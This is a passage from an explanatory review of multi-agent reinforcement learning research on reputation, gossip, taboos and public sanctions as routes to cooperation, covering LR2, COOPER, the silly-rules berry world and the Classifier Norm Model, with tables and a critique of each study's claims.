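| Apples per agent | peak of 67, then about 50 | above 110, lowest of the three | above 110 | above 110, highest |
| Sustainability | fell from 480 to 260 | higher, varied widely between runs | higher still | highest |
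| Equality | baseline | about the same as baseline | high | lower than baseline |
| Share of beam hits on agents in bad standing | lowest | intermediate | intermediate | highest |

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collected their apples, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Agents in all three reputation conditions also spent less time in time-out than agents without reputation.

Most of the gain appeared at radius 0, so it came from the reputational reward and the assessment rule rather than from gossip. An agent that eats 110 apples in 1,000 steps earns 0.11 per step from them, while its reputation can add or subtract up to 1 per step. The rule also specifies much of what sustainable harvesting requires. The agents still had to learn how to move around the map, which apples to leave and when to fire, and they ended up with more apples as well as better reputations.

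Gossip had a smaller, mixed effect. It made sustainable harvesting more consistent between runs, and when gossip had an infinite radius, agents aimed the beam more accurately at those in bad standing. Wu suggests that this accuracy may explain the lower equality, because everyone can then recognise an agent with a bad reputation, and repeated time-outs may leave it little chance to recover.

### Learning how to judge

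In LR2, short for Learning with Reputation Reward, agents work out for themselves how to rate one another. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that each has four neighbours. Each agent has two separate neural networks. One chooses whether to cooperate or defect against all four neighbours, given the agent's own reputation and theirs. The other gives each neighbour a score between 0 and 1, given the neighbours' moves and the current reputations. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the scores its neighbours give it, and it scales the agent's reward:

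reward = payoff × [β + (1 − β)P]

With β = 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps 60 per cent of its payoff, and an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps all of it. With β = 1, reputation has no effect on reward.

Training alternates between the two networks. Agents first use the scaled reward to improve their choice of moves. They then play again with their updated policies, and each agent adjusts how it scores others based on the payoffs it receives now that its earlier scores have influenced its neighbours' learning. It compares its payoff from each neighbour with its average payoff from all four. (The paper's formula sums these four differences, which always gives zero, so the method presumably uses them separately.) An agent therefore rates others out of self-interest, because a neighbour that loses reward for defecting may learn to cooperate.

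The designers also penalised agents for scoring a neighbour differently from how that neighbour's other neighbours scored it. A light penalty, with a weight of 0.2, produced the most cooperation. When the temptation to defect was strongest, a weight of 1 produced the least.

In these games, two agents each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with two other groups of agents. Agents in the first group saw only their neighbours' past moves. Agents in the second learned to score one another and saw the scores, but the scores did not affect their reward (β = 1).

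| Game | Past moves only | Scores seen, no effect on reward | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| T = 1.3, S = −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

In the milder dilemma, learned scores were enough to produce cooperation without changing the reward. This is one of the clearer cases of agents learning to cooperate through reputation. However, each agent faced the same four neighbours throughout an episode, so the agents may have learned something close to direct reciprocity. In the harder dilemma, cooperation depended entirely on the scaled reward.

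The table shows how the scaling affects the rewards of a cooperator with a reputation of 1 and a defector with a reputation of 0. It uses T = 1.3 and S = −0.33, which appear to be the payoffs in one of Ren and colleagues' further tests.

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator | Defector, β = 0.5 | Defector, β = 0.6 | Defector, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.60 | 3.12 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 1.95 | 2.34 | 2.73 |
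| 2 | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0 | −1.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scaling turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating brings more reward than defecting if enough neighbours also cooperate. At least two neighbours must cooperate when β = 0.5, three when β = 0.6, and all four when β = 0.7. The measured cooperation rates at these settings were 98, 82 and 15 per cent.

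This also fits what happened during training. Half the agents began as cooperators, scattered at random. Cooperation fell at first, because agents hadn't yet learned to score each other and defectors kept their reputations. Cooperators survived in clusters, where most neighbours also cooperated, and these clusters grew once the scores became accurate. By the end of training, defectors had reputations below 0.1, but cooperators' reputations averaged only about 0.75 at T = 1.37. At that reputation and β = 0.6, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours receives 2.40 and a defector in the same place receives 2.47, so a cooperator receives more than a defector only if all four neighbours cooperate. Cooperation at T = 1.37 was just 15 per cent.

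### How much did learning to judge add?

The learned scores amount to image scoring, the rule of approving of cooperators and disapproving of defectors. Ren and colleagues also ran agents under four fixed assessment rules and found these cooperation rates.

| Assessment rule | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
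| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed rules. Image scoring does almost as well everywhere, and simple standing does better at the two highest temptations. The agents did find a workable rule without being told it, and they avoided stern judging, which failed completely here despite its good record in evolutionary models.

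The cooperation is also fragile. When 10 per cent of the agents gave most weight to their game payoffs and little to reputation, cooperation at T = 1.30 fell from 82 to 35 per cent. With 30 per cent of such agents, it disappeared. An LR2 agent loses reward for a bad reputation only because its designers programmed it to, and an agent without that programming loses nothing directly. Its neighbours can still respond by defecting, but that evidently wasn't enough to make it cooperate.

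COOPER's designers raise a different objection, which is that because reputation multiplies the payoff, it also multiplies losses. With β = 0.5, an agent that loses 0.1 by cooperating with a defector receives a reward of −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 if its reputation is 0, and −0.1 if its reputation is 1. An agent with a better reputation is therefore penalized more for cooperating alone, which is common while a norm is still forming.

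The objection is correct for an isolated cooperator, as the bottom row of the table of rewards shows. Among cooperators, however, a good reputation multiplies gains, which is how LR2's clusters grow. More generally, the scaling can offset only a limited temptation to defect. COOPER's designers use a donation game in which helping costs 0.3 and gives the partner 0.5. Two cooperators with perfect reputations each receive 0.2. A defector with a reputation of 0 that exploits a cooperator receives half of 0.5, or 0.25, so defecting brings more reward even when everyone else cooperates and every score is accurate. COOPER's designers found that LR2 struggled in harder dilemmas, and they lowered the cost to 0.1 for their comparison. Mutual cooperation then brings 0.4, and exploiting a cooperator still brings 0.25.

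### Learning how to judge and whom to believe

COOPER, short for Cooperation with Emergent Reputation, is the system in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It adds no reputational term to the reward. Each agent has an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1, which is reset to 0 at the start of an episode. Agents meet in random pairs, but each one gossips only with its neighbours in a social network. A time step runs as follows:

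1. The **gossip module**, a small neural network, combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours. It takes the place of DeGroot averaging, so the agent can learn how much weight to give to what it hears.
2. The **policy** chooses whether to cooperate, based on the agent's updated opinion of its partner, what its neighbours think of the agent itself, and anything else it observes.
3. Both agents act and receive their payoffs.
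4. The **interaction module**, another neural network, revises the agent's opinion of its partner in the light of their last two encounters.

At the end of each episode, every agent trains separately on its stored experience by reducing a loss with three parts:

loss = L_env + λ_ent × L_ent + λ_conf × L_conf

L_env is the usual policy-gradient term, which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the agent expected. L_ent encourages exploration by favouring less predictable choices. L_conf pushes the agent to conform to the reputation norms already present in the population. The designers set the weight of L_conf to 0.5 when they placed a COOPER agent among agents with fixed rules, and to 0 when all agents were learning. They describe the system as learning entirely from the environment's rewards, which is true only in the second case.

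In the tests with fixed rules, one COOPER agent joined nine others. The nine raised their opinion of a partner by 0.25 when it cooperated, lowered it by 0.25 when it defected, and passed these changes on to their neighbours. When the nine played tit-for-tat and also defected against anyone in bad standing, the COOPER agent quickly learned to cooperate.

A harder test used agents that defected against everyone whose reputation was not above 0.5. A COOPER agent has to help such a partner three times before the partner's own observations raise its opinion above that threshold. Each act of help reduces the COOPER agent's reward by 0.3, for a total of 0.9. Two given agents meet only about five times in an episode, and the two remaining meetings can return at most 0.7, if both agents cooperate in the first and the COOPER agent defects in the second. Winning over partners one by one would therefore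 lose reward, so cooperation is worthwhile only if other agents hear about it. The COOPER agent nevertheless learned to keep cooperating, and the others began to cooperate with it. When it was well connected in the network, they also began to cooperate with each other. The COOPER agent had thus learned the role that Anastassacos and colleagues gave to their seeded agents.

In a mixed population, the COOPER agent cooperated at a high rate with tit-for-tat players and conditional defectors, and slightly less often with unconditional cooperators. It exploited unconditional cooperators only a little, which its designers attribute to the risk to its reputation. All of these populations already had an assessment rule when the COOPER agent arrived, and the conformity term encouraged it to fit in.

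When ten COOPER agents learned together from scratch, no such rule existed. In the donation game with a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.5, they cooperated about 73 per cent of the time on the most favourable network. They cooperated more than LR2 agents did in the easier game with a cost of 0.1. Agents without reputation modules ended up defecting. COOPER agents also did better than two methods in which agents try to influence how their opponents learn. In the Coin Game, where an agent must first learn to move and tell the coins apart, COOPER improved cooperation only moderately. Its designers suggest that the agents would need more information about past behaviour to do better.

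Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation considerably, and removing the interaction module prevented it altogether. Without the interaction module, nothing an agent does can change anyone's opinion of it, so agents can only gossip about the initial opinions.

The starting opinion also had a large effect. Cooperation was 73 per cent when all opinions started at 0, 56 per cent when they started at −1, 48 per cent when they were random and 38 per cent when they started at 1. The designers suggest that opinions starting at 1 can only go down, which leaves too little contrast between good and bad agents. The system also depends on honest gossip, since cooperation fell from 73 to 47 per cent when agents could manipulate the opinions they passed on.

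### Who meets whom, and who hears what

In LR2 the grid determines who plays against whom, whereas in COOPER the network carries only gossip and partners are random. Ren and colleagues varied the number of opponents and whether the opponents stayed the same.

| Opponents | T = 1.30 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 fixed neighbours | 97% | 65% |
| 4 fixed neighbours | 82% | 15% |
| 8 fixed neighbours | 1% | 0% |
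| 1 from the whole population | 99% | 99% |
| 4 from the whole population | 99% | 98% |
| 8 from the whole population | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues credit part of LR2's success to the clusters that form on the grid. Clusters seem to protect cooperators there, but the table suggests that the grid reduces cooperation overall. With four opponents, agents with fixed neighbours cooperated far less than agents in a mixed population, which has no fixed neighbourhoods where clusters could form. The number of opponents mattered more, since cooperation disappeared in both arrangements when agents had eight. This is possibly because an agent makes a single move against all its opponents, so with eight, its scores have less influence on each one and it learns less from the result.

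COOPER's designers compared three kinds of gossip network. In a fully connected network, every agent hears every other. In a small-world network, agents sit in a ring and hear their nearest neighbours, but some links are rewired at random to distant agents. In a scale-free network, agents join one at a time and tend to link to those that already have many links, which produces a few well-connected hubs and many "leaf" agents with few links. Cooperation was highest in the scale-free network and lowest in the fully connected one, so more gossip didn't mean more cooperation. The designers note that hubs also help sustain cooperation in evolutionary models, but the comparison is loose because the network in those models usually determines who plays whom rather than who hears gossip from whom.

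Cooperation also fell as the population grew, from 73 per cent with 10 agents to 40 per cent with 30 and 34 per cent with 60. The designers suspect that news travels too slowly in larger populations, since two agents in the scale-free network are about 1.6 links apart on average with 10 agents and about 3 with 60. The larger populations also had fewer training updates, which could be part of the explanation. Agents update their neural networks once per episode, and all three populations trained for 30,000 steps, but the designers lengthened episodes from 50 steps with 10 agents to 300 with 60 so that agents would still meet each other about five times. The smallest population therefore had about 600 updates and the largest about 100.

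### Does a reputation norm emerge?

The COOPER paper reports that cooperation and a shared reputation norm emerge together. To find out what the agents had learned, the researchers measured how likely each agent was to cooperate with a partner, given their last two encounters. In the fully connected network, all ten agents had converged on the same strange pattern. They tended to do the opposite of what they had last done with a partner, defecting if they had cooperated and cooperating if they had defected.

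The designers sum up this behaviour in two rules. An agent cooperates if its opinion of its partner is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6, and between those values it is more likely to cooperate the higher its opinion. It then lowers its opinion of the partner by about 1 if it cooperated, or raises it by about 1 if it defected. Two agents that start with opinions of 0 therefore both cooperate and earn 0.2 each. Their opinions of each other drop to −1, so next time they both defect and earn nothing, which brings their opinions back to 0. They keep alternating and each average 0.1 a round, half of what they would earn by always cooperating.

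Alternating is not a Nash equilibrium under these rules, although the designers say it is. If one agent defects in the first round, it earns 0.5. The rules then make it cooperate in the second round while its partner defects, so it loses 0.3. Its total is 0.2, the same as if it had followed the rules throughout. But this calculation assumes that the agent goes back to following the rules after it deviates. If it defects in the second round as well, it earns 0 instead of −0.3, and its partner's opinion of it still returns to 0, because that opinion depends only on what the partner itself did. The partner then cooperates again in the third round. An agent that always defects therefore earns 0.5 every other round, or 0.25 per round on average, compared with 0.1 for following the rules.

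The opinions in this account record whose turn it is to receive help. They don't work as reputations in the usual sense, because they are no worse for an agent that never helps. The leaf agents in the scale-free network behaved similarly. They cooperated only sometimes if both agents had cooperated last time, and always otherwise. A partner could therefore count on a leaf agent's help after exploiting it, but not after cooperating with it. Under the leading eight rules, agents generally do the reverse, helping those who cooperated last time and refusing those who defected.

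The two rules are a simplification, and the full system may contain penalties that they leave out. They omit gossip and the effect of an agent's own reputation on its choices, although agents with a better reputation were more willing to cooperate. The designers also infer from the experiment with different starting opinions that agents in the scale-free network tended to think better of cooperators than of defectors. Even so, the evidence is stronger for a shared pattern of behaviour than for a norm that members uphold by treating defectors worse. A direct test would be to put one agent that always defects into a trained population and see whether it earns less than the others.

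## A hand-written taboo and rewards for enforcing it

COOPER agents had to develop a norm for themselves, and it is doubtful whether they did. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) instead wrote a taboo into a simulated world, made offenders visible and rewarded agents for punishing them. The agents had to learn only to enforce the taboo and comply with it. They learned both faster when the world contained a second taboo that served no purpose, which the researchers call a "silly rule".

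### The berry and the mark

Eight agents forage on a grid of 33 by 12 squares in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each berry they eat is worth 4 points. Berries come in 24 colours. They regrow quickly, so agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act. From then on, every berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point.

Agents can't see that they are poisoned, so a learner has to trace its lower rewards back to one of the many berries it ate earlier. The discount factor is 0.99, so a loss 100 steps away gets about 37 per cent of its full weight. The agents' neural networks also train on stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and the start of its effects fall in different stretches.

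An agent that eats a pink berry harms only itself, so foraging here is not a social dilemma. The agents' problem is that they don't know which berry to avoid. A taboo can help if other agents punish the eater soon after it eats, because an immediate loss is much easier to learn from than a delayed one.

When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it change colour, and it stays marked until one of them hits it with a punishing beam. It cannot see its own mark. In a manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain that the problem would be trivial if it could, since it would see at once which berry had caused the mark. An agent loses 20 points for firing the beam but gains 35 if its target is marked.

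| Target | Punisher's reward | Target's reward | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

If an agent isn't sure whether its target is marked, firing gains points on average only when the probability p that the target is marked exceeds 4/7, since the expected gain is 35p − 20. Firing also takes time that the agent could spend eating. Eating a harmless taboo berry brings 4 points but risks losing 35, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below about 11 per cent. Because there are so many other berries to eat, an even smaller risk should deter agents.

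Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, the pink berry was taboo, which they call the "important rule". In the third, the pink berry and one harmless berry were both taboo, and eating either one produced the same mark. Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, eight of which played in any one episode. The researchers trained 15 populations in each condition with a taboo and five in the condition without one. Because agents in the same population affect one another's learning, the researchers treated each population as a single data point in their statistics.

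### Enforcement first, then compliance

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid pink berries. The time they spent poisoned did not fall at any point in about a billion steps of training.

Agents in groups with a taboo learned in stages. First they stopped hitting unmarked agents, which reduces the reward of both agents involved. Next, hits on marked agents rose steeply as the agents became better at catching offenders. Finally, both these hits and the number of taboo berries eaten declined, which shows that the agents had begun to comply. By then, groups with a taboo were earning more total reward than groups without one, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

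At first, agents with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished one another more than agents with one taboo. Punishment and the total number of forbidden berries eaten later fell faster and to a lower level with two taboos, even though twice as many colours were forbidden. These agents also eventually spent less time poisoned.

The second taboo also raised the group's total reward, but only for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the two sets of rules in each. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (t = 3.94, 3.26 and 2.43), and the first two differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The paper shows the returns only in a graph, but with 15 populations under each set of rules, these t values correspond to gaps of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard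 deviations.

The paper's abstract reports the improvement in returns without mentioning that it was temporary. An earlier preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), is clearer about this and suggests two reasons why less poisoning did not bring a lasting gain. Punishing agents for eating a harmless berry reduces the group's total return, and agents may have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly, which would also mean eating less. The preprint reports another lasting benefit of having two taboos. Some populations with a single taboo went back to punishing unmarked agents after learning not to, while none with two taboos did. The researchers don't know why, and they note that such relapses are common in deep reinforcement learning.

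### More offenders to practise on

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to the fact that enforcement takes the same skills whatever the rule is, while compliance has to be learned separately for each forbidden colour. To enforce any taboo, an agent has to recognise a marked agent, chase it and aim the beam. If all colours are equally common, an agent that eats at random commits an offence with one berry in 24 under a single taboo and one in 12 under two. The second taboo therefore gives beginners about twice as many offenders to practise on. They learn to punish well sooner, so penalties follow offences more quickly and reliably, and agents find it easier to learn which berries to avoid, including the pink one.

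Among populations trained under the same rules, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weak with two (−0.39), where it could easily be due to chance.

They also tested agents outside the game. They copied each agent at 20 points in training and placed each copy, with learning turned off, in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to hit the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the pink berry than agents trained with one. Again, early readiness to punish was associated with later avoidance of the pink berry, with correlations of −0.86 under one taboo and −0.46 under two.

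These tests confirm that the agents had learned separate responses to marked agents and to pink berries. They don't establish that practice in punishing caused the better compliance, because some populations may learn everything faster. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, because the researchers chose which populations had the second taboo, but a second taboo changes more than the amount of practice. For example, more frequent penalties might make agents warier of berries in general. The study didn't train a population with only the harmless taboo and then introduce the useful one, which would show more directly whether skill in enforcement carries over.

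In the preprint, Köster and colleagues also varied the number of agents (6 to 10), the number of berry colours (16 to 28) and the poison's delay (50 to 150 steps). They expected the second taboo to help more in crowded worlds, where agents see more offences and travel less far to punish them, and in worlds where the poisonous berry is harder to identify. The advantage tended to be larger in such worlds, but it did not rise steadily. They measured the advantage in the part of training where it had been significant in the standard setting. This favours the standard setting and may be one reason the advantage was greatest with eight agents.

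### The earlier argument for silly rules

The term "silly rule" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, in which Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) argue that pointless rules help people judge whether their group still enforces the rules that matter. They define an important rule as one that directly benefits others when someone follows it, such as a speed limit. A silly rule, such as a dress code, has no such effect. (By this definition, the taboo on pink berries is itself silly, because following it directly benefits only the agent that does so. Köster and colleagues use "important" for rules that affect welfare, including the follower's own.)

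The main example of "silly" rules comes from arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Ethnographers found that the men carried 402 arrows on nine hunting trips and used nine. One man who made much longer arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialise with the rest of the village. The rules matter a great deal to the Awá, and "silly" means only that they have no direct material effect.

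In the model, members of a group meet in pairs, and an outsider may break a rule at the expense of one of them, the victim. The other member is a bystander. Some members always punish as bystanders and others never do. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Leaving costs aside, belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile if more than half of its members are punishers. Members don't know the true share of punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet, and they can leave the group for a payoff of 0.

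Silly rules add interactions in which the victim has nothing to lose but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every one on whom its payoff depends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if silly interactions don't lower payoffs, the disadvantage of not knowing the share of punishers vanishes as the proportion of silly interactions, d, approaches 1. In the proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to stay. On average, √(1 − d) of these are important, so as d approaches 1 the member can learn as much as it likes at almost no risk. At d = 0.99, it watches 10 interactions and expects 0.1 important ones. At d = 0.9999, it watches 100 and expects 0.01.

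In practice, punishers give up a small amount of payoff in every interaction to signal that they will punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members to see when the information is worth this loss. When 60 per cent were punishers and members were already confident of this, silly rules only lowered payoffs. As the loss per signal grew, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.

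The result changed when members had the same initial estimate but little confidence in it. A confident member starts as if it had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so one more non-punisher lowers its estimate from 60 to 59 per cent. An uncertain member starts from the equivalent of 1.2 and 0.8, so a single non-punisher lowers its estimate to 40 per cent, which may be enough to make it leave a good group. When signals reduced payoffs only slightly and nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members because staying brought losses.

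Both arguments depend on silly rules giving agents more to learn from with little loss. In the berry world, an agent that obeys the second taboo still has 22 harmless colours to eat. But members of the 2019 groups already know the rules and how to punish, and are uncertain only about one another. Köster and colleagues describe their agents' task as more basic, because the agents have to discover what the beam does and when using it brings a reward. Neither model explains why anyone punishes, since some members of the 2019 groups always do and the designers of the berry world reward agents for it.

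### Why the designers wrote the rule

Köster and colleagues set the taboos themselves so that they could vary them and observe the effect on enforcement and compliance. They cite a precedent from medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare acts unlawful, but no public force punished offenders. Citizens had to shun outlaws and could take their property. The berry world likewise has a central rule and voluntary enforcement, and the 35 points pass from the offender to the punisher. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes such rewards as one way societies overcome the second-order free-rider problem.

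The agents started with only pixels and basic movements, and still had to learn that a change of colour made another agent worth hitting, how to catch that agent, and which berries led to punishment. In an article of the same title for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) present this learning as the advantage over game theory, where a modeller has to specify in advance how everyone's actions combine into payoffs. In a payoff matrix, punishing is a single choice that needs no practice, so this benefit of a silly rule couldn't appear.

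The designers nevertheless supplied the solution to the original problem, because they knew that pink berries were poisonous and made them taboo. A group that banned one of the 24 colours at random would have only a 1 in 24 chance of choosing the right one. The gain over groups without a taboo therefore shows how valuable a correct taboo is once a group has one, but does not show how a group might find it.

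The comparison between one taboo and two is more informative, because both conditions had the same mark and the same reward per correct hit. It shows that an extra rule can speed up learning when agents are rewarded for enforcement, but not that agents will enforce rules when doing so lowers their own reward. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, a bystander gives up 0.5 to impose a fine. Here, a bystander earns 15 for a correct hit, nearly as much as from four berries, and loses that reward if another agent hits the offender first. If punishing lowered an agent's reward instead, a second taboo would give agents more offences to punish at a loss and might well discourage enforcement.

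Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve. They suggest that in human groups the reward could come from a slight tendency to conform, combined with punishment of those who fail to punish. They conjecture that if their world also marked agents that ignored an offender, the others would learn to punish those agents too. The 20-point loss for hitting an unmarked agent already stands in for the penalty a real group would have to impose on people who punish without cause.

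They also do not explain where taboos come from. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), norms emerged spontaneously. The ten most common included one that looks sensible, against taking an isolated apple, and one that looks pointless, against moving while facing east, but each accounted for less than 1 per cent of occurrences. Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the berry world's rule, which they call "hand-crafted", with a classifier that agents learn from one another's sanctions.

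## Learning what the group punishes from public sanctions

In the Classifier Norm Model, which Vinitsky and colleagues released in 2021, an offence is whatever the agents have tended to punish so far, whereas the designers of the berry world decided which berries were taboo. Each agent can observe every punishment in the group and uses these observations to learn to predict which behaviour the group will punish. It receives a small pseudo-reward for punishing in line with its predictions.

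### A shared record of sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues define a sanctioning opportunity in an ordinary Markov game as a situation in which agent i could reward or punish agent j. In their experiments, this happens whenever j is within range of i's beam. Firing at j counts as disapproval (z = 1), and anything else i does counts as approval (z = 0). The context of the opportunity, c, is what i had observed and done up to that point.

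After every step, all agents receive a list of the sanctioning opportunities that arose in the previous step, each recorded as (i, j, c, z). A game with such a list is a Markov game with public sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of drivers, who can sanction another car by honking whenever it is within earshot. The shared list could be a database to which every car uploads its camera footage and a note of whether it honked. Gossip could play a similar role among people.

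All agents know from the start which acts are sanctions. In human groups, convention determines this, according to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), so newcomers have to learn it. Approval is also defined very broadly. An agent that ignores an offender because it is busy eating counts as approving, so a single approval is weak evidence of what the group accepts.

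In principle the context can include everything agent i has seen, but Vinitsky and colleagues use a single image because agents in their worlds change colour to show what they last did. They compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over its face and inferring that the child took the cookie, without having seen it happen.

### Two worlds with several ways to cooperate

In both worlds, agents have to do some unrewarded work, which creates a free-rider problem. The work only helps if most agents do the same kind, which also creates a start-up problem, because early efforts are wasted if others choose a different kind.

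**Allelopathic Harvest** comes from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020). In the version that Vinitsky and colleagues use, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant a berry in another colour. Eight agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. The chance that a berry ripens is proportional to the number of berries of its colour, so the total harvest of a colour grows with the square of its share. The table shows the resulting rewards, taking the harvest of a single-colour field as 1 and assuming that the agents share each colour's harvest equally.

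| Field | Total harvest | Reward to those who prefer red | Reward to those who prefer green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All red | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All green | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any single colour is better for everyone than an equal mixture, but the two groups disagree about which colour. Replanting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a single-colour field as a sound investment, because agents can establish one fairly quickly if they all join in and then harvest much faster for the rest of the episode.

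**Clean Up with a start-up problem** is a variant of Clean Up with two types of pollution. Apples grow faster the more unequal the amounts of the two types are. If agents clean both types equally, no apples grow. (The formula in the paper's appendix would make apples grow at almost the same rate whatever the agents did, so it probably contains a misprint. If a factor of 0.25 should divide rather than multiply, the growth rate is zero when the types are equal, a third of its maximum at 60 to 40 and over 80 per cent of it at 70 to 30.)

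In both worlds, an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and agents that eat without working turn grey. A grey agent is therefore usually a free-rider. Agents can also fire a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. If another hit follows within 50 steps, the target loses 10 reward and disappears for 25 steps. Firing takes a step but carries no other penalty. Agents can have selfish reasons to fire, since a frozen rival cannot reach the nearest berry.

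The designers had to adjust the colours to make them a reliable sign of cooperation. In Allelopathic Harvest, a coloured agent that eats a berry turns grey with a probability equal to the share of berries not of the dominant colour. A planter therefore stays coloured for an average of two berries when half the berries are the dominant colour, and for ten when 90% are. Without this rule, agents in an almost uniform field had little left to replant and looked like free-riders, so they learned to recolour berries rapidly just to keep their own colour. In Clean Up, an agent that has cleaned can eat 20 apples before it turns grey.

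### Predicting what the group will punish

Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network Ψ that takes the context of a sanctioning opportunity and outputs the probability of punishment. It trains on the public record by reducing the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/M) × Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

where M is the number of opportunities. If the classifier outputs 0.8 and punishment follows, that opportunity adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to the sum. If no punishment follows, it adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The loss is therefore lowest when the outputs match how often agents actually punish in each context.

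The appendix describes an important change to this loss. For each update, Vinitsky and colleagues sample 32 opportunities that ended in punishment and 1,024 that did not, and average the loss over each group separately, so both groups have equal weight however rare punishment is.

Suppose agents encounter grey and red agents equally often, and fire at grey ones in 6 per cent of opportunities and at red ones in 2 per cent. Under the plain formula, the classifier's outputs would approach 0.06 and 0.02. With equal weighting, the outputs depend only on each colour's share of the punished cases and its share of the unpunished ones. Grey agents make up 75 per cent of the punished cases and about 49 per cent of the unpunished ones, so the output for grey becomes 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.49), or about 0.6. The output for red becomes about 0.33. In general, the output exceeds one half for anything that agents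 punish more often than average, even if they seldom punish it.

### A decision to punish

The classifier affects behaviour through a pseudo-reward. When an agent punishes another, it gains α if its classifier's output was at least 0.5 and loses β if the output was lower. An agent that does not punish gets no pseudo-reward. The agent's policy also receives the classifier's output as an input, which shows whether punishing would gain α or lose β.

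| World | Gain for an expected punishment (α) | Loss for an unexpected one (β) | Reward for one fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 or 2 |
| Clean Up with a start-up problem | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

In Clean Up, an agent competing with another for a single apple can secure it by freezing its rival. If the rival is grey and the classifier's output is 0.6, freezing it earns the agent 1 for the punishment and 1 for the apple. If the rival is red and the output is 0.33, the agent gains 1 for the apple but loses 2, so it does better not to freeze its rival. In Allelopathic Harvest, however, an agent that freezes a red rival to secure a berry of its favourite colour gains 2 and loses only 0.4, so selfish attacks on cooperative agents can still be worthwhile.

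The pseudo-reward removes the second-order free-rider problem by design. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, an α of 1 would turn the bystander's loss of 0.5 into a gain of 0.5. However, the designers did not specify which behaviour to punish and added no reward for complying. An agent learns to comply because other agents freeze it or make it lose 10 when it does not.

### More coordination, but no less punishment

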